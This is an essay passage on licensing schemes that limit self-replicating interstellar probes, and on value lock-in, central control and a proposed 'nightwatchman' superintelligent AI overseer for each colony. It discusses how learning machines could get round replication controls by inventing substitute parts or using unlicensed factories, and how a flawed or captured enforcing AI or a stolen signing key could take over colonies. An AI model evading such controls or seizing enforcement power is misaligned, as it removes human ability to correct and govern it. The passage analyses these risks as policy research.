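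Neither model includes a licensed force of hunters whose numbers stay constant. In Forgan's first equation, prey decline whenever there are more than 450 hunters at a star. A constant force of 1,000 would take about 9 million years to reduce 1,000 prey to fewer than one. But stationing 1,000 hunters at each of 100 billion stars would require 10¹⁴ machines, about 250 times as many as Barlow's entire expedition. Forgan's rates are only illustrative, and if hunters were 1,000 times as effective, one per star would be enough. The origin would still need to maintain armed machines throughout the galaxy, perhaps for longer than the exploration lasts.

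The hunters would also have to obey their own licences. If they could replicate, their verifiers would depend on the same premise as other probes' verifiers. If they couldn't, licensed factories would have to keep replacing them. Freitas and Merkle record that the computer scientist Bill Joy considered a comparable defence against nanotechnology "so outlandishly dangerous" that nobody would try to deploy it. They replied that blocking research on defences would leave people helpless against anyone who built dangerous replicators anyway. Their argument is stronger for detection and containment than for self-replicating hunters.

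Chen and colleagues also recommend against programming a badly mutated probe to stop replicating, advice that an origin using licences should probably reject. Their concern is that linking self-recognition to replication might create predators that feed only on the original probes. Predators that don't depend on the originals would replace them and continue to multiply, which Chen and colleagues assume is what the makers want. For an origin trying to limit the number of probes, exponential growth by a mutated line is the worst outcome, so it would prefer that such a line stop, even at some risk to the expedition.

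### What a probe must be unable to do

A licence can reliably limit a probe's replication only if the probe cannot complete a working copy without something the licence controls. The probe's makers would therefore have to remove or restrict several abilities that make self-replicating probes attractive.

| The probe must be unable to | Reason | Cost to the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Make every part of a copy | Otherwise it needs nobody's permission | The origin must supply a part that lasts for up to millions of years |
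| Invent a substitute for the missing part | A determined probe may have centuries to try | The probe is worse at repairs and at using unfamiliar materials |
| Obtain the part from an unlicensed source | One careless colony could supply a runaway | Colonies must guard their stocks and cannot freely help each other |

Restricting invention may have the most serious drawbacks of these. Ellery and Eiben propose fixing the connections in their machines' neural networks so that they cannot learn new behaviour. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the adjustment each circuit may need to work properly, since no two manufactured circuits are quite identical. An interstellar probe would need still more flexibility, because it has to mine asteroids that its makers have never examined. The better it is at solving unexpected problems, the more likely it is to find a way to build copies without the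 rationed part.

Ellery and Eiben would also stop the machines from transmitting to one another, to deny them extra computing power. An expedition that depends on licences cannot ban all transmissions, because colonies have to report their surveys, pass on requests and warn each other about stolen keys. At most, the makers could limit these messages to a few fixed formats, which would make it harder for probes to exchange new designs but also to share useful discoveries.

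Ellery and Eiben doubt that anyone can fully control machines that learn and evolve, and warn that partial control may be worse than none because it gives an "illusion of control". The warning goes too far for probes, since a check that stops nearly all accidents is valuable even if it can't stop a deliberate redesign. But an origin that mistook protection against accidents for protection against disobedience might launch probes it would otherwise have kept at home.

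The safest approach would be to make every probe in a few central factories and leave the probes unable to reproduce. Ellery and Eiben considered a similar approach for the Moon and rejected it as impractical because it would give up most of the benefit of self-replication. A probe that needs one part from home is a compromise. It can still use local material for nearly all of each copy, but the number of probes can grow only as far as the supply of that part allows.

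None of these restrictions would stop an outsider who has the blueprint and an unrestricted factory. They could build the missing part or redesign the probe to work without it. The origin would have to counter that threat by keeping the design secret, watching for unlicensed launches and having defenders in place before one succeeded.

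## Who controls the keys and what they can lock in

If the makers can stop probes from copying themselves without a licence, whoever signs the licences decides which probes have descendants. The civilisation that launches the probes might adopt the scheme purely for safety and still gain lasting power to govern distant colonies.

### How a permission to copy becomes a power to govern

The simplest use of this power is to favour some lines of descent over others. Barlow already does so for practical reasons. Among his later colonies, only the "branch nodes" launch probes that can reproduce, about ten each, and someone has to choose which colonies become branch nodes.

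The signer could make one line of colonies far outnumber another without attacking or punishing anyone. Suppose one colony and all its descendants get licences for ten copies each, while a second colony and its descendants get five each. After five generations, the newest generation has 100,000 colonies in the first line and 3,125 in the second, or about 3% of the total.

A signer can also attach conditions to a colony's next licence, such as paying a tax, sharing discoveries or banning a religion. This works only on colonies that want to expand, and the signer has to rely on reports about whether they complied.

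Control over the blueprint includes control over a probe's goals, because the blueprint contains the software that sets them. It might also contain digital minds or the founding laws of a settlement. A verifier that checks the blueprint's hash rejects every unapproved change, whether it came from a cosmic ray or from a colony's decision to reform its laws. The colony could radio its new ideas to the copies, but the copies would still start out with the values the origin approved.

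These early choices may be hard to reverse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that star systems appear easier to defend than to attack, so the first to settle one could keep it. It also calculates that the minimum energy needed to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute. If both claims are right, someone who controlled the licences even briefly could determine who held much of the galaxy long afterwards.

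### What lock-in means and how long it could last

Value lock-in is the lasting entrenchment of one set of values or institutions. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of society as becoming locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work.)

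The philosopher William MacAskill uses this definition in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI. He prefers it to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can escape, because rulers might be able to change their society but never want to. By his definition, an origin that approved only three of a thousand possible blueprints would lock in a great deal, even if it let the colonies choose among the three.

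The essay summarises how AGI could preserve a constitution indefinitely. Rulers would build an AGI with the goal of enforcing it and enough power to do so. They would store copies of the AGI in several places and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

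Storing the goals accurately is the easiest part. If they take up as much memory as the blueprint and are also kept in five copies with daily repairs, the chance of any uncorrected error in a billion years would be about 1 in 56,000. This assumes that memory upsets are independent and that someone keeps replacing the hardware. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could disrupt an institution that preserved its goals this reliably.

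The economist Robin Hanson had objected to a similar argument from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* in his essay *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software can last forever but "consistently rots". He also doubts that an AI's values would be in a separate module that its makers could freeze while the rest of the system kept learning.

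The last objection is the most serious for probes. If an AI's goals are spread throughout what it has learned, keeping a perfect copy of the original file won't stop its behaviour from changing as it learns more. Reloading the original would help reveal the change, but the original might give no sensible answer to a question its makers never imagined. For example, a constitution that limited "copies" might not settle whether a digital mind sent by radio counts as one. Software rot is less of a threat, since it mostly happens when the surrounding hardware and software change, and a probe's makers could keep those fixed.

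Hanson adds that even a power that ruled Earth's civilization for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but a billion years is about 100 times the length of Barlow's expedition.

### The case for central control

Without central control, the probes that spread fastest may take everything. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who send "seeds" to other stars, where the first to arrive keeps the star. In the model, competition at the frontier pushes the expected number of surviving seeds per colony down to one. A colony that expected more than one survivor could accept heavier losses in exchange for speed, and its descendants would pull ahead.

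For example, suppose every colony launches 1,000 seeds to stars 100 light-years away and spends 1,000 years building them:

| Strategy | Seeds that survive | Time per generation | Distance covered in 66,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, at 1% of light speed | 10 | 11,000 years | 600 light-years |
| Reckless, at 2% of light speed | 1 | 6,000 years | 1,100 light-years |

A reckless line of probes that loses 999 of every 1,000 seeds can still reach new stars first. A careful line must then become equally wasteful or lose those stars to it. Licences could prevent this race because the origin could limit the number of copies and refuse to approve a blueprint with a faster engine.

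Control has to be in place early. Hanson (2008) argues in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that a fast-growing home civilization could send richer and more advanced forces to overrun colonists who broke the rules, but that this becomes much harder once growth and innovation at home slow down. When enough colonists with different aims are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from the centre no longer work. Colonists at the frontier would then spend almost nothing on luxuries and strip each star's resources as quickly as they could.

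The race may not go this far. *Space races* points out that Hanson's model has many short hops and therefore many generations in which the fastest can win. An origin that sent probes directly to distant galaxies would give competition much less time to work. Barlow's expedition, with about 1,000 generations, is closer to Hanson's case. Hanson thought there was at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants. He also expected some colonists to stay behind after the frontier had passed, and thought their values could be almost anything.

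Central control also lets the origin stop replication later. If scientists discover in year 5,000 that the probes are destroying something valuable, the origin can withhold the next licences, provided it has licensed only one generation at a time. If it had given every probe permanent permission, it would have to persuade them all to stop or defeat them.

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts that a strong world government would ban interstellar colonies or try to control them tightly, because independent colonies could undo its limits on population, competition and changes in values. One lasting failure of control could be enough to undo those limits, since the escaped colony would keep expanding. If the risks are independent, an even chance of no escapes among 400 million replicating colonies requires each colony's chance of escaping to be no more than about 1 in 580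 million. Hanson doesn't endorse such a ban, but by his argument a government that cared about its rules would want control before the first launch.

### An overseer on every probe

A distant government can't respond quickly to a colony that breaks the rules. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to enforce them. The idea appeared briefly in a supplement to *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people.

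Forethought argues that even if every star system can defend itself, a single one could harm all the others. It could start a wasteful race for resources or create suffering on an enormous scale. If physics allows, it might also trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy all matter in a bubble growing at the speed of light. Punishment would come too late, so the rules need an enforcer already present in the system.

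The nightwatchman would stay more powerful than anything else in its colony. It would monitor industry and new AI systems, and block any launch that lacked a copy of the nightwatchman or broke the rules against racing. It would prevent other prohibited activities, such as building weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Otherwise, the inhabitants would govern themselves.

A nightwatchman could also enforce agreements. Suppose someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy each promise to run computations that the other values. If the partner in Andromeda cheats, the news takes about two million years to reach Earth, and the partner on Earth may keep its side of the bargain all that time. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could inspect the computers and enforce the contract immediately. A signer on Earth could only refuse the cheat's next licence, millions of years later.

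| | Signed licences | Nightwatchmen |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The origin or a signer it has appointed | An AI in the colony, following common rules |
| What they control | The building of new probes | Launches, dangerous weapons, extreme cruelty and perhaps contracts and taxes |
| What they need to know | The licence, the blueprint and any reports | What every large factory and computer is doing |
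| If the origin disappears | Replication stops when the licences run out | The AI keeps enforcing its last rules |
| Worst failure | A probe copies itself without a verifier | A flawed or captured AI rules the colony |

The proposal addresses the main weakness of licences, since a nightwatchman could see a factory building a probe without a verifier and stop it. But the nightwatchman needs far more power to do this, and it still needs keys. Forethought wants legitimate authorities to be able to update the rules, for example after a vote or when someone discovers a new danger. A nightwatchman 1,000 light-years away would presumably recognize a genuine update by its signature. Someone who stole that signing key could give orders to the strongest power in every colony, which is much worse than being able to license extra probes.

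Forethought acknowledges that a bug shared by all the nightwatchmen would be disastrous, but also that using several designs raises the chance that at least one is flawed. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using one design gives a 1% chance that every colony is affected. Using ten independent designs equally gives about a 10% chance that at least a tenth of the colonies are affected. Ten designs are better if the damage stays local, but a single design is about ten times as safe if one rogue colony could destroy all the others.

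The surveillance might be temporary. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once probes have settled every reachable star and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. That separation would contain a disaster such as vacuum decay, but would not prevent cruelty within a galaxy. Forethought would probably oppose the whole plan without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only their narrow rules.

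### The case against central control

The people who write the rules will probably get something important wrong. Slavery was legal in most of the world in 1700. If a government of that time could have fixed its laws in every future colony, no later reformer could have changed them. Today's governments probably make serious moral errors too. Forethought accepts that its proposal is a lock-in event and wants careful reflection first, which may mean delaying the launches.

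Hanson thinks the institutions needed for such a delay are themselves dangerous. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that a central power strong enough to limit competition might impose its own values, and that values would probably converge much faster under such a power than through competition. An origin that spent 1,000 years deciding what to lock in would first need a government that could stop everyone else from launching during that time.

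Central control also makes the keys worth capturing, especially if signers can impose broad conditions. Splitting a key among nine holders protects it from a thief, but not from a political movement that wins over five of them. Even without starting a runaway, the movement could license only blueprints that contained its own ideology, and every verifier would accept the signatures as genuine. Revocation would be little help, because the people entitled to revoke the key would be the ones abusing it.

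The settlers' distant descendants will never have agreed to the licence terms. Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation", and that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. People on Earth are also born under laws they did not choose, but many of them can vote to change those laws within their lifetimes. For a colony 10,000 light-years away, a vote on a proposal from Earth would take 20,000 years, or 800 generations at 25 years each. The first settlers could accept the terms for themselves, but their consent is a weak basis for binding people born 20,000 years later.

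The problem is worst if the origin dies out. It is sensible for machines exploring empty systems to stop replicating when no licence arrives, but an inhabited colony might need new ships to leave a dying star, and the only people who could permit them would be gone. A nightwatchman could still approve the launch, but if only the origin could amend the nightwatchman's rules, any mistakes in them would be permanent.

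### Choices that shift the balance

#### Limiting numbers or conduct

An origin that limits only the number of copies can prevent a race and keep the option to stop, while leaving each colony free to run its own affairs. It cannot prevent cruelty in a colony that never asks for another licence. Limits on conduct could deter some of that cruelty, but they require surveillance and give the signer a say in almost everything. Licences are much better suited to limiting numbers than conduct, because a verifier can count copies but cannot judge how a colony treats its people.

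Approving a blueprint hash can also mean approving a culture. The origin could separate the two by storing the machine designs and the cultural material in different memories. The hash would cover the constructor, verifier, engine and controlling software, while the colony could fill the second memory with whatever laws, books or minds it liked. The constructor must not be able to take instructions from the second memory, or someone could hide a design for an unlicensed probe there and have it built. Even then, any minds stored there might design one after they arrived.

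#### One authority or several

Suppose three powers share control and each has an independent 10% chance of turning abusive. If any one of them can issue licences alone, there is a 27% chance that at least one will misuse that ability. If all three must sign, the chance of joint misuse is 0.1%, but there is a 27% chance that an abusive member will block everyone else. Requiring two of the three reduces both risks to about 3%.

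Dividing control of the keys among several powers works only if their interests differ. Three governments that all feared independent colonies would probably refuse the same requests. Finney's suggestion that 80% of humanity should approve each design would spread power much more widely, but would still give the colonists no vote.

#### Ending or amending the scheme

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Its main example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Member countries began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

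Whether renegotiation is feasible depends on how fast the probes spread. At Barlow's pace, the frontier would be only about 180 light-years away after 20,000 years, and a question and answer would take about 360 years, so the colonies could renegotiate an expiring scheme several times over. If the frontier advanced at half the speed of light, it would be 10,000 light-years away, and a single exchange would take another 20,000 years.

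The makers must also choose what happens when the scheme expires. If verifiers then approved everything, a faction that wanted unlimited copying would only have to block a new agreement until the deadline, and a faction that wanted no more colonies could do the same if verifiers refused everything. A better default would pass authority to the settled systems while keeping a limit on the total number of copies.

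Forethought warns that rules that are too hard to amend could block moral progress, while rules that are too easy to amend could let rogue actors rewrite them. If each colony has one vote on amendments, the signer can sway the result by licensing more copies for the side it favours. Suppose 60 of 100 colonies oppose an amendment. If the signer licenses ten copies for each of the 40 supporters and none for the opponents, and the copies vote like their parents, support rises from 40% to 88%. The origin should therefore fix each region's share of the vote in advance, so that issuing more licences to one region doesn't increase its influence.

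#### Handing authority to the colonies

Giving every settled system its own unrestricted root key would end its dependence on Earth. But with enough colonies, at least one would almost certainly misuse its key, which could start runaway replication.

As a compromise, a settled colony could choose the stars, timing and laws of its offspring, while the origin or a council of regions kept control of the family ceiling, which caps the number of descendants a probe may have. The colony should receive these powers on a fixed date or after a test that neighbouring colonies can check, because an origin that alone judged when a colony was ready could delay the transfer forever.

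The same arrangement could work if civilisation on Earth died out. After 1,000 years of silence from Earth, the power to raise ceilings would pass to a majority of regional councils, whose public keys the probes would already carry. Replication would still need signatures, so jamming Earth's signals would not be enough to permit it. But someone who controlled most of the councils could use jamming to seize Earth's authority, so the councils would need to send messengers to Earth before taking over.

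### A colony that Earth refuses

Suppose a colony 100 light-years from Earth has two million inhabitants, unlike Barlow's colonies, which have none. It asks for a licence to build two copies and send them to an empty system 40 light-years away. Earth's approved blueprint requires permanent software from Earth to govern every new settlement. The colonists have replaced this software with an elected assembly in their blueprint, but left the constructor, verifier and engine unchanged. They send Earth a billion bits of changes, which take about 12 days to transmit at 1,000 bits per second.

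| Years after the request | Event |
|---|---|
| 100 | The request reaches Earth |
| 110 | Earth refuses because the blueprint has changed |
| 210 | The refusal reaches the colony |
| 215 | The colony appeals and offers to let its neighbours inspect the verifiers |
| 315 | The appeal reaches Earth |
| 325 | Earth decides the appeal |
| 425 | The decision reaches the colony |

Earth has reasonable grounds for caution. An elected assembly might vote to build probes without verifiers. If Earth approves this change, thousands of other colonies may ask for similar ones. Earth can reverse a refusal later, but it cannot recall probes that have already launched.

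The colonists can reply that the delay harms them. Unless people live much longer by then, everyone who made the request will have died before the first answer arrives. People who had never seen the colony chose the software the colonists object to, and that software could fail or be captured too. A refusal also does almost no harm to people on Earth, so they have little reason to consider whether their fears are realistic.

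The result depends largely on how the makers designed the scheme:

| Design | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Earth approves the whole blueprint | Earth refuses, and an appeal takes another 215 years |
| Earth approves only the machinery and the number of copies | Earth grants the licence, because neither is in dispute |
| Three of five neighbours within 50 light-years decide | The colony gets an answer in about 100 years, but a neighbour may want the same star |
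| The colony has authority within a family ceiling | The colony approves the copies itself |
| A nightwatchman enforces only Forethought's narrow rules | It allows the launch if both copies carry nightwatchmen |
| Earth is extinct and nobody has inherited its authority | The colony never gets an answer |

On these facts, Earth should grant the licence. Its best argument for refusing is the risk that the new settlements will abandon their verifiers, and it can reduce that risk by having neighbours inspect both copies and by giving each a low family ceiling. Requiring Earth's software as well would add some protection, but it would deny self-government to everyone born in the new settlements.

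Refusing could also make the danger worse. Two million people with a factory and several centuries may be able to build a probe without a verifier. If they see no lawful way to leave, more of them will support building one. Such probes would have no limit on copying, and their builders would have no reason to cooperate with Earth. Earth would have a stronger case for refusing if the colonists had altered the verifier or rejected an inspection, because it could then no longer rely on the limit of two copies.
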